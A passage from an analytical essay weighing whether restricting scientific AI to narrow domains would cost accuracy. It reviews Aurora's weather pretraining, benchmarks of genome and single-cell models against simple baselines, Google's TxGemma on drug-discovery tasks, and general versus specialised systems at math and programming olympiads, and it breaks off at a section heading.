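A narrowness rule that applied only to finished models would probably preserve the accuracy gains from shared pretraining. Microsoft could still pretrain one network and release separate models for pollution, waves and weather. The pollution model also predicts wind and temperature, and the wave model was fine-tuned on weather and waves together, so a strict reading of the rule might count each as covering two domains. But forbidding that overlap would make little sense, because a model has to predict the wind to predict where smoke will go.

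A rule that kept every stage of training within one domain could do more damage. If weather and air chemistry counted as separate domains, the pollution model would lose its pretraining, and its error might roughly double.

Even then, weather services could keep running CAMS, which a rule about AI wouldn't affect because it is physics-based. Public forecasts would therefore lose only the small difference in accuracy between Aurora and CAMS, not half their accuracy. The greater loss would be speed, which matters most to countries and companies that can't afford a supercomputer.

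Limits on the scale of training would hardly affect Aurora today. Training it on 32 A100 chips for two and a half weeks would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips had run at full speed, but the real total was probably much lower because they often had to wait for data. Aurora is therefore near the point where MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, and far below the maximum it would allow.

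### One planet's air and water

Aurora is arguably not a broad model. Its pretraining data cover temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and similar variables on Earth. The base model can't read text or predict the shape of a protein, and few people would call it general. If a regulator treated the atmosphere and ocean as one domain, every version of Aurora would count as narrow.

Existing practice supports grouping weather, atmospheric chemistry and ocean waves together. CAMS is ECMWF's weather model with added chemistry, and ECMWF's wave forecasts come from the same weather model with an ocean wave module attached. Forecasters linked these subjects long before they used machine learning because the physical processes are connected.

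If we accept this objection, Aurora is weaker evidence against a narrow-science policy. It shows that a model of air chemistry can benefit greatly from learning about weather first, but not whether weather or air chemistry models would benefit from learning about molecules or genes. Bodnar and colleagues suggest that Aurora could also learn to predict floods, wildfires, crop yields and even pollination, but they don't test this. These tasks are progressively further from atmospheric physics, so they would better show how far the benefit of pretraining extends.

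## Genes and cells, where simple specialists have held their own

Pretraining on weather data may have roughly halved Aurora's error on air pollution. Biologists have also tried pretraining models on DNA and on measurements of single cells, but so far it has worked much less well. In several careful tests, a small model trained only for the task matched or beat large pretrained ones.

Most of the pretrained models in these tests were broad only within one field. They learned from many genomes or many kinds of cell, but not from chemistry or weather, so most narrow-science policies would permit them. The tests are therefore evidence about whether broad pretraining helps, but only indirect evidence about whether mixing sciences does. They also show how comparison with a weak baseline can make a broad model look better than it is.

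### Small networks against large genome models

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) noticed that many developers compared new pretrained models only with other pretrained models. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, they compared pretrained models with specialist models in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting.

The genomics test has 18 tasks. In each, a model must predict what a stretch of 200 to 600 DNA letters does, for example whether it contains a promoter, where a cell starts reading a gene. Ten of the tasks concern chemical marks on yeast histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around.

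The specialists were convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the sequence to detect patterns. Xu and colleagues started with two standard designs and tuned them separately for each task:

1. A search program chose how wide each layer's filters should be and how far apart the letters they read should lie.
2. A second program tried 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and dropped the worst ones early.
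3. The team trained the best version of each design in full, and kept the design that did better on data held back for this purpose.

All of this took a little over two hours of computing on one chip. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. (The two middle columns are averages calculated from the scores on single tasks.)

| Model | DNA letters in pretraining | Histone marks, 10 tasks | Other tasks, 8 | All 18 |
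|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned specialist | None | 0.694 | 0.846 | 0.761 |
| Wide ResNet, a specialist without the tuning | None | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.694 |
| Caduceus-PH | 35 billion | 0.635 | 0.838 | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 174 billion | 0.573 | 0.858 | 0.700 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human genomes | 20.5 trillion | 0.460 | 0.831 | 0.625 |

The tuned specialist has the best overall average, but its lead comes from the histone tasks. The many-species Nucleotide Transformer is slightly ahead on the other eight tasks. I conclude only that pretraining on DNA failed to help on more than half of this benchmark, not that it is useless.

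The last two rows compare two models with 500 million parameters each. The one trained on many species did better with less than a hundredth of the data, and most of its advantage is on the yeast tasks. A model trained only on human DNA is poorly prepared for yeast, so this is some evidence that breadth within genomics helps.

### Satellite images and forecasts

In satellite imaging, the pretrained models kept a small lead. The best, DOFA-Large, averaged 78.8% over nine tasks, compared with 77.9% for the tuned specialist and 74.0% for a standard network without the tuning.

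For forecasting, the best specialist was a method about a century old. Autoregression predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

next value = α₀ + α₁ × (latest value) + α₂ × (the value before that) + …

Xu and colleagues let the sum include up to 512 past steps, which gives a model of at most 513 parameters. Across seven datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, its average error was 0.551. The best pretrained model in the main comparison, TTM, had an error of 0.538 with about 5 million parameters. Standard software for a method closely related to autoregression usually uses only about five past steps, and its error was 0.896.

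Some of these models were pretrained in a distant field, which gave them little or no advantage over the specialists. Several of the forecasting models were built on pretrained language models. Their errors ranged from 0.545 to 0.603, and only the best of them beat the specialist's 0.551. A vision model pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 76.7% on the satellite tasks, about a point below the tuned specialist.

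Pretraining was more useful when data was scarce, as Baxter's theory predicts. In repeat tests with a fifth of the training data, the tuned specialist's score in genomics fell from 0.761 to 0.595. The many-species Nucleotide Transformer's score fell only from 0.700 to 0.656, which put it first, with Caduceus-PH second at 0.610. Two pretrained models also beat the specialist on satellite images, by about two to three points, and TTM kept its small lead in forecasting. Biologists often have only a few hundred examples of what they want to study, so a benchmark with tens of thousands per task may understate how much pretraining can help them.

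### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

Every cell in a body has nearly the same genes, but different cells use them to different degrees. Biologists can turn a gene up or down with CRISPR gene editing and then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. These experiments, called perturbations, help them find targets for drugs. Biologists can't test every pair of genes in every kind of cell, so several groups have pretrained models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

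In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five of these pretrained models: scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE. They also tested GEARS and CPA, two deep learning models without such pretraining.

The first test used cancer cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. The models trained on the results for all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The main measure of error covered the 1,000 most active genes.

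The simple rival, the additive baseline, assumes that two effects just add up:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity.

If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is normally 5 and rises to 7 after A alone and to 6 after B alone, the baseline predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 after both. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

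Additive predictions miss interactions between two genes, which are often what biologists want to find. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities, or about 4%. None of the deep models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from normal, even though this is a task where their complexity could have helped. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had activated.

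The second test asked about genes that the models had never seen perturbed. One baseline always predicts the average response in the training data. The other is a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where *Y* holds the activity of every measured gene after every perturbation. Each row of *G* describes a measured gene in ten numbers, each row of *P* describes a perturbed gene in the same way, *W* holds the weights that the model learns, and *b* is the average. None of the deep models in this test consistently beat either baseline.

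The linear model also allows a direct test of transfer, because *G* or *P* can hold descriptions from another source. With gene descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average but didn't consistently beat the version built only from the training data. With descriptions of perturbed genes taken from experiments on a different cell line, it consistently beat everything else. So knowledge from perturbation experiments did transfer between kinds of cell, but huge collections of undisturbed cells added little.

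Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and ran the deep models mostly on their default settings. They asked the original developers to review their code, and a correction from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse.

They also explain that the pretrained models had looked better at first because the linear model in scGPT's own evaluation was easy to beat, as it seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene.

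### The argument over metrics

Other groups have reached similar results. In a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that a simple baseline outperforms the best deep learning methods. *Systema* compared three established methods with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the methods and the averages performed about equally well.

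A model can score well by predicting the average effect every time, partly because many perturbations affect the cell in similar ways. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) therefore treats beating the average as the sign that a model has learned something about particular genes.

The choice of score can also hide differences between models. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model tested could approximate a cell's overall activity after a perturbation, but that they did much worse at predicting the change from normal, which is what an experimenter wants to know.

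Defenders of pretraining reply that some metrics are unfair to pretrained models. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks with metrics on which these models do better. It says "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics according to the intended use.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues found a clear error in a common evaluation procedure (*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, 2026). Many models predict a single average cell, which the evaluation software copies to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 normal cells, this can multiply the test statistic by about 7.6, so tiny predicted changes look significant. Under one popular metric, the winner changed in 86.7% of cases when the researchers counted more genes.

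After allowing for this, they ranked eight methods on six datasets. A random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, came first using facts about each gene from Gene Ontology, a public database that biologists compiled by hand. The same kind of random forest came second using scFoundation's gene descriptions, so pretraining had evidently captured useful information, though it was slightly less useful than the database.

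### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public competition makes it harder for developers to choose a weak baseline or a favourable metric. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, with new data on 300 genes whose activity it had reduced in human embryonic stem cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics".

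Almost every model in the competition did worse than the baseline on average error, but the rules didn't penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. One of those measured how distinguishable the predictions were from one another, and teams could raise it by making every predicted change larger. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the biotechnology company took a much simpler model to the top of the leaderboard during the competition.

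The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained cell model with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. It had found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores.

The top two teams also used descriptions of proteins from models trained on protein data. Arc Institute says such descriptions helped across the top teams but gives no figure. Knowledge does seem to have crossed from one domain to another here, but this didn't require a pooled model, because one narrow model supplied inputs to another. A narrow-science policy could allow this even if it banned training on proteins and cells together, provided the regulator didn't count the borrowed inputs as a second domain.

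The 2026 competition was harder. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen no perturbations, and six metrics decided the ranking, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November. In its press release, Illumina credits a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments covering more than 200 cell lines. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all relied on real experiments.

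This agrees with what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found on a small scale, that perturbation data from other cells helps most. This data is expensive, but it comes from the same domain, so a specialist model could use all of it.

Better measurements might also help. Cellular Intelligence, a drug company, announced a study in November 2026 that tested more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level. Many current techniques capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, and the researchers found that collecting more cells may not make up for the missing molecules.

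### Newer models that claim to beat the baselines

Several papers from the past year claim better results. *PerturbDiff* (2026) is the most useful for judging pretraining, because it compares a pretrained version of its model with one trained from scratch. The version trained from scratch beat the other methods on nearly all metrics on two large datasets and came second on a smaller one. Pretraining improved predictions of which genes change, but it made predictions of average gene activity slightly less accurate on one of the large datasets and left them about the same on the other. Most of the progress here came from a better design, which could also be used in a specialist model.

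*CellMSA* (2026) reports more accurate predictions than two of the Arc Institute's cell models and raw gene activity, on 100 perturbations in four cell lines. This does not show that it beats the linear model or the random forest.

CellGemma is closer to what a narrow-science policy might forbid, since Google DeepMind built it on Gemma 4, a general language model. Google DeepMind trained it on more than 564 million cell states, and it predicts how cells respond to drugs, immune signals and genetic changes. The *CellGemma* paper claims the model captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a statistical average, and says its predictions led to candidate drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy in the laboratory.

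If outside tests confirm these results, CellGemma will be a useful tool, but we still wouldn't know whether it needed a language model. The 50% figure compares CellGemma with an average, which the best linear model in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests also beat. The figure also combines the effects of language pretraining, the cell data and several design choices, such as giving each human gene its own token. To separate them, someone would have to train the same network on the cell data alone.

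As of November 2026, some newer models probably beat the simple baselines, at least on some metrics. But the independent comparisons don't show a reliable advantage from pretraining on large collections of undisturbed cells, and the clearest gains have come from more perturbation data. So far, none of this evidence shows that a narrow-science policy measurably reduces accuracy on this task.

### What Evo 2 lost by leaving out viruses

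Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is a rare case in which developers deliberately restricted the training data and measured the effect. They trained it on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect complex organisms, such as people and other animals, to make the model less useful for causing harm. Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses and well on the kinds of genome it was trained on, so the loss was mostly where the developers intended. A narrow-science policy could cause more widespread losses, because it would separate whole fields, while this restriction removed one dangerous subject and kept the rest of biology together. Measuring Evo 2's loss exactly would require training a second version with the viruses included.

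### How much a weak specialist can distort the result

Xu and colleagues' figures show how much the result depends on which specialist the pretrained model is compared with. In forecasting, the best pretrained model leads the standard software by 0.896 − 0.538 = 0.358, but it leads autoregression with a long memory by only 0.551 − 0.538 = 0.013. About 96% of the first gap therefore came from comparing the pretrained model with a badly set-up specialist. In genomics, the best pretrained model beats the standard network by 0.031 but loses to the tuned one by 0.036.

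A developer who wants to show that a broad model beats a specialist should therefore tune the specialist about as hard as the broad model. Using the same poor settings for both isn't enough. The test should also include simple methods, because comparing the cell models only with one another would not have shown how little they were adding.

A narrow win for a specialist deserves as much suspicion as a narrow loss. Xu and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for their own satellite networks but only four learning rates for each pretrained model, although they gave the pretrained models some advantages in how they chose the final version. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. More effort might have improved the pretrained models in both studies.

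## A language model for drug discovery tasks

Google's TxGemma and its forerunner, Tx-LLM, are general language models fine-tuned to answer questions about drugs. Tx-LLM started from Google's PaLM-2 (Zambrano Chaves, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Tx-LLM*). TxGemma starts from Gemma 2 and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025, *TxGemma*).

Both teams took 66 prediction tasks from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets for drug development. Many are about small molecules, and others involve proteins, cell lines (cells that laboratories grow for experiments) or the results of clinical trials. Researchers have usually trained a separate model for each task, while TxGemma handles all 66 with one set of weights.

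### Turning a molecule into text

A language model takes text as input, so the developers wrote each molecule in SMILES, a text notation that uses letters for atoms and other symbols for bonds and rings. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. The developers wrote proteins as strings of letters, one per amino acid, and used the ordinary names of diseases and cell lines.

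Each training example has up to four parts. For the task of predicting whether a drug can reach the brain, they are:

1. **Instruction.** Answer a question about drug properties.
2. **Context.** A few sentences explain that the blood-brain barrier blocks most foreign drugs.
3. **Question.** Does this molecule (A) not cross the barrier or (B) cross it? The molecule follows as `CN1C(=O)CN=C(C2=CCCCC2)c2cc(Cl)ccc21`.
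4. **Answer.** (B).

For tasks with a numerical answer, the model gives a whole number from 0 to 1,000, which the software converts back to the original units.

During testing, the prompt also contains ten similar molecules with their correct answers. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when they varied the number of examples or left them out.

### What "comparable on 50 of 66" means

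Wang and colleagues report that the largest TxGemma beat the best specialist on 26 of the 66 tasks, and either beat it or scored within 10% of it on 50. The corresponding figures for Tx-LLM were 22 and 43.

The scores in the TxGemma appendix give lower totals than the paper reports. TxGemma beats the specialist models on 22 tasks, ties on one and loses on 40, and the other three tasks have no specialist score for comparison. The paper's total of 26 wins probably includes the tie and those three tasks. Applying the 10% rule directly gives 42 tasks, or 45 if those three are included. The paper plots some errors on a logarithmic scale, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

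The 10% rule is also generous. Many of the tasks are scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One such task is predicting which protein fragments bind to MHC class 1, the molecules that display fragments to the immune system. TxGemma scores 0.929, which counts as a near match because it is only 6% below the specialist's 0.986. But TxGemma ranks 71 out of 1,000 pairs wrongly, five times as many as the specialist's 14.

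### Which tasks the specialists won

The table sorts the 63 tasks that have a specialist score by what the model has to read.

| Input | TxGemma won | Specialist won | Specialists' largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A molecule with a disease or cell line | 9 | 2 | Error of 9.2 against 17.3 on one measure of how well two drugs work together |
| A molecule alone, or a reaction | 11 (and 1 tie) | 27 | 41.5% against 8.4% correct at working out a molecule's ingredients |
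| A molecule and a protein | 0 | 6 | Squared error of 0.15 against 0.63 for binding strength |
| Proteins or nucleic acids | 2 | 5 | Correlation of 0.74 against 0.28 for how cells repair DNA after gene editing |

TxGemma does best when part of the input is ordinary language. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues saw the same pattern in Tx-LLM and suggest that the base model had already learned something about diseases and cell lines from its training on general text. The specialist model for clinical trials represents a disease as a point in a network of relationships, which may carry less information than text does.

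The fairest comparison is on 22 tasks about how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and whether the drug is toxic. A public leaderboard ranks specialist models on these tasks using standard training and test data. TxGemma beat the best specialist on three tasks, tied on one and lost on 18. The three wins could be due to chance, because in each case the specialist's score falls within the 95% confidence interval around TxGemma's.

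TxGemma lost on all nine of the leaderboard tasks that require predicting a number. MolE, which was trained on many tasks but only on small molecules, also beat it on all nine. A rule that treated small molecules as one domain would permit MolE.

For most of the other tasks, Google's researchers took the specialist models' scores from published papers, and some of those models are old. Four of TxGemma's wins, all on drug combinations, are over a single model from 2018. The model it was compared with on identifying carcinogens dates from 2009. These wins may partly reflect weak baselines, as in the tests of cell models.

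The bias can also favour the specialists. In five of the six drug-protein binding tasks, TxGemma's test used a "cold-start" split, which keeps some drugs or proteins out of the training data entirely. If a specialist's published score came from an easier split, the comparison exaggerates its lead.

### From wins to differences in error

If a researcher can use whichever model is better for each task, losing access to TxGemma would do no harm on tasks where a specialist model performs better. A policy of keeping scientific AI narrow would reduce performance only where TxGemma is better, by roughly the gap between the two models' scores.

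By these published scores, 41 of the 63 tasks have no policy cost. The table gives four that do and two that don't:

| Prediction | Best specialist | TxGemma 27B | Loss without TxGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a phase 1 trial succeeds (AUROC) | 0.576 | 0.622 | 46 more wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000 |
| Whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells (AUROC) | 0.874 | 0.884 | 10 more wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000 |
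| How much two drugs reinforce each other (average error, Bliss scale) | 4.56 | 4.16 | 0.40 points more error |
| Whether a molecule causes cancer (accuracy) | 77.0% | 85.7% | About 5 more mistakes in 56 molecules |
| How easily a drug passes through intestinal cells (average error, log scale) | 0.285 | 0.401 | None |
| Which ingredients make a given molecule (accuracy) | 41.5% | 8.4% | None |

TxGemma's gain on phase 1 trials is real but of limited use, since its score of 0.622 is still much closer to guessing than to perfect ranking. The result on carcinogens depends on about five molecules, though it looks impressive as a percentage.

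Some of the specialists' leads are much larger. The specialist predicts the right ingredients for about 42 of every 100 molecules, compared with 8 for TxGemma. For intestinal permeability, errors are measured on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten, so a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.9 with the specialist (10^0.285) and 2.5 with TxGemma (10^0.401).

Across all the tasks, TxGemma's median lead is about 5% of the specialist's score or error when it wins, and its median deficit is about 10% when it loses. These percentages mix different kinds of score, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that specialists win more often and by larger margins.

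### How much came from general pretraining?

The base models were poor at these tasks. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.500 on hERG, which is no better than guessing, while TxGemma scored 0.884. In the earlier study, the smaller Tx-LLM beat its base model on 60 of 66 tasks, and the larger one did so on 63.

These comparisons show that fine-tuning was essential, but they don't isolate what general pretraining contributed. A base model may encode useful facts about biology and still be unable to apply them to a SMILES string until it has been trained on thousands of examples. Measuring pretraining's contribution would require training the same network on the 66 tasks from random starting weights, and neither paper reports doing so.

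TxGemma's success on tasks that include text is indirect evidence that pretraining helps. However, Gemma 2 could have memorized trial results from its training data. Wang and colleagues searched that data for the test molecules and proteins. They found no matches for most tasks, and removing the matches they did find did not significantly change performance. They also found no sign that the model linked SMILES strings to the molecules' chemical names. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the gain.

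### Did proteins help with molecules?

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tested transfer more directly by fine-tuning one copy of the smaller Tx-LLM on all the datasets and another on only the small-molecule datasets. The copy trained on all the datasets did better on 43 of 56 tasks involving small molecules. The team calls this evidence of positive transfer between different kinds of drug.

I think the 43 overstates the benefit of broad training. In 17 of the 56 tasks, the input also includes a protein, a disease or a cell line, and the copy trained on everything won all 17, often by wide margins. For example, its predictions of how cancer cells respond to a drug had a correlation of 0.876 with the real results, compared with 0.075 for the molecule-only copy. A third copy, trained on just the 22 leaderboard tasks, reached 0.146 without any data on drug response. The molecule-only copy did even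 worse, so it probably hadn't been trained on this task either. If so, the gap shows only that a model does better on a task it was trained on.

The other 39 tasks use molecules alone and are a better test. The copy trained on everything did better on 26 of them and worse on 13. If the two copies were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty. For example, training on everything raised the correlation for a drug's half-life from 0.316 to 0.525, but lowered the AUROC for crossing the blood-brain barrier from 0.860 to 0.805.

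Even this gain may not come from the protein data. If the molecule-only copy was not trained on those 17 tasks, it also lacked hundreds of thousands of examples of drugs acting on cells, which a small-molecule specialist could use. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues suggest that the additional training steps may have helped by moving the model further from ordinary language. The best specialists still scored higher on both half-life (0.547) and the blood-brain barrier (0.915).

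Training on many drug tasks seems to help a model learn a new one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both TxGemma and plain Gemma 2 to predict serious side effects in clinical trials from the drugs' SMILES strings. TxGemma matched Gemma 2's accuracy with less than a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The advantage shrank when both models were also given a written description of each trial.

### A larger model helps, but wins no more tasks

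The larger Tx-LLM beat the smaller one on 57 of 66 tasks, and the 27-billion-parameter TxGemma was significantly better overall than the two smaller versions. On the blood-brain barrier task, for example, the three TxGemma versions scored 0.864, 0.874 and 0.907, from smallest to largest.

But size has almost no effect on the number of specialists beaten. By the appendix's scores, the smallest TxGemma beats 22, the middle one 19 and the largest 22. (*Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) credits the result on 50 tasks to the middle model, but Wang and colleagues report it for the largest.)

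Under MIRI's draft treaty, developers could not train a new base model as large as Gemma 2 27B without an exemption. A smaller base model would lose some accuracy, but it could still beat specialists on about as many of these tasks. However, Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation from a larger model, so a developer with no large model to distill from might not get such a good small one.

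### What different rules would cost

A rule that counted drug discovery as one application would allow TxGemma, so these results would imply no loss of accuracy under that rule. Google's *Introducing TxGemma* describes the prediction version as tailored for narrow tasks, and Google's *Model documentation* says this version takes a narrow form of prompt.

Fine-tuning also removed some of the model's general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the prediction version scored 53.6%, down from 75.4% for Gemma 2. Wang and colleagues made a chat version that kept most of this knowledge by using general data for 70% of its fine-tuning. It scored 73.9% on MMLU but did a median of 11% worse than the prediction version on the drug tasks. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the chat version had much less drug data, which may explain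 its worse results.

A stricter rule might treat molecules, proteins and clinical trials as separate domains. It would forbid TxGemma, but if it covered only finished models, a developer could still fine-tune Gemma 2 for clinical trials alone. The test on side effects suggests this could work well, because plain Gemma 2 came closer to TxGemma once it had the trial descriptions. Neither paper compares TxGemma with a separate language model fine-tuned for each of the 66 tasks, which is the comparison needed to judge this rule.

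A ban on broad training at every stage would rule out both approaches. The loss in accuracy could be as large as the full gap on the 22 tasks that TxGemma wins, and larger if newer general models have widened that gap. Developers of specialist models might recover part of the loss by replacing the older ones. They would have most trouble with tasks that depend on written descriptions, since a model trained only on drug data may contain little information about a disease beyond its name.

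Some of these gains may already be unavailable to the public. Google openly released versions of TxGemma trained only on data licensed for commercial use. The results for those versions leave out the three clinical trial tasks and both tasks on how cancer cells respond to drugs. Those tasks account for five of TxGemma's nine wins on inputs with text.

### Has the balance moved in 2026?

Newer papers disagree about whether general models are more accurate than specialised ones. Stepan N. (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, concludes that the leading general models now outperform specialised chemistry models where data is scarce. The specialised models, such as ChemBERTa and MoLFormer, were pretrained on large collections of molecular structures so that chemists could fine-tune them on small experiments, often with fewer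 than 100 measurements. These models are themselves general tools within chemistry, so beating them is a weaker result than beating the best specialist on each task.

By contrast, the drug discovery company Insilico says some of its specialist models match or beat much larger general ones on relevant benchmarks, according to the trade publication Drug Target Review. The results come from Insilico's own benchmark, so they need an outside check. The specialist models also appear to be language models that Insilico trained further on biological data. If so, a ban on broad pretraining could affect them too.

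Neither claim covers the 66 tasks, so we can't say whether a new TxGemma would win more of them against today's specialists. Any advantage general models may have when data is scarce was hard to see in 2025. Of the eleven tasks with a specialist score and fewer than 650 training examples, TxGemma won three, tied one and lost seven.

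## Mathematics, where general models overtook specialised provers

TxGemma lost to specialised models on most of its tasks, but in mathematics general models have overtaken specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics. A year later it used a version of its general language model, which scored higher. By the end of 2026, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

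A rule that forbade those models would give up a lot of mathematics, even if they had learned nothing useful from other subjects.

### Two Olympiads, a year apart

The Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points. In 2024 AlphaProof took the algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 took the geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned:

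1. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
2. A second network searched for a proof or disproof of each one.
3. When Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it, which prepared it for harder problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a program that works out the consequences of geometric facts. In the contest, it added a point to the diagram and found a proof within 19 seconds.

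Google DeepMind's 2025 entry was Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons at length before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that it reached gold-medal standard (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model got the same score as Deep Think.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
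|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold | Gold |
| Language of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Within the contest limit | Contest conditions, according to OpenAI |
| Graders | Two eminent mathematicians, using the Olympiad's rules | The Olympiad's own coordinators | Three former medallists, in OpenAI's own test |

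The extra seven points equal one problem, and the two contests had different problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The working conditions changed more. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into formal language before the systems could start. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think worked from the official wording and finished within the four and a half hours allowed. It may still have used a great deal of hardware in that time, because it explores many lines of reasoning at once.

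The comparison also spans a year, so it doesn't show how Deep Think would have done against a formal prover of the same date. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind was still improving its own formal prover.

### How general and how narrow the systems were

Deep Think was a general model, but its developers prepared it for the Olympiad with extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of high-quality solutions, and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. OpenAI's model may have had less preparation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company didn't train it specifically for the Olympiad, and notes that it used no tools. It could still have had any amount of other mathematical training, and The Decoder reports criticism of OpenAI for not disclosing the training data or the cost.

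The 2024 specialists weren't entirely narrow either. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and Gemini supplied its practice problems by translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. Such writing is far more plentiful than human-written Lean proofs, so translation gave AlphaProof much more material than a purely formal system would have had. Cell models in the Virtual Cell Challenge similarly used descriptions of proteins from other models.

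AlphaGeometry 2 is a better example of a narrow system. Its language model uses Gemini's design, but Google DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry data. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor. Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* later reported that it had reached the level of gold medallists in geometry. Specialised models can do very well in a closed subject where a program can generate unlimited correct examples.

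### A specialist and the next general model

OpenAI made a similar comparison in programming and published more of the details. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers three systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained to reason step by step. The second, o1-ioi, is a copy of o1 trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The third, o3, is a later general model with no hand-built strategy for contests.

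The o1-ioi system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs that it had also written. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs, the same limit as for human contestants. With o3, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 for which the model had used the most computing.

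At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about average for the contestants. It would have scored 156 if 50 of its programs had been picked at random. On the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360, though OpenAI ran that test after the contest. During training, o3 learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

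This looks like a clear win for generality, but the ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, complicate it:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, general | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and moving from the specialised system to o3 raised the rating by another 510. Specialisation therefore helped about as much as the next generation of general model, and o3 was trained with much more computing power than o1. The researchers don't report results for o3 with the same specialisation, which might have scored higher still.

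Hand-built strategies can still be useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level at the 2025 contest. That model is also general, so a developer can combine a broad base with narrow methods.

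### From contests to open problems

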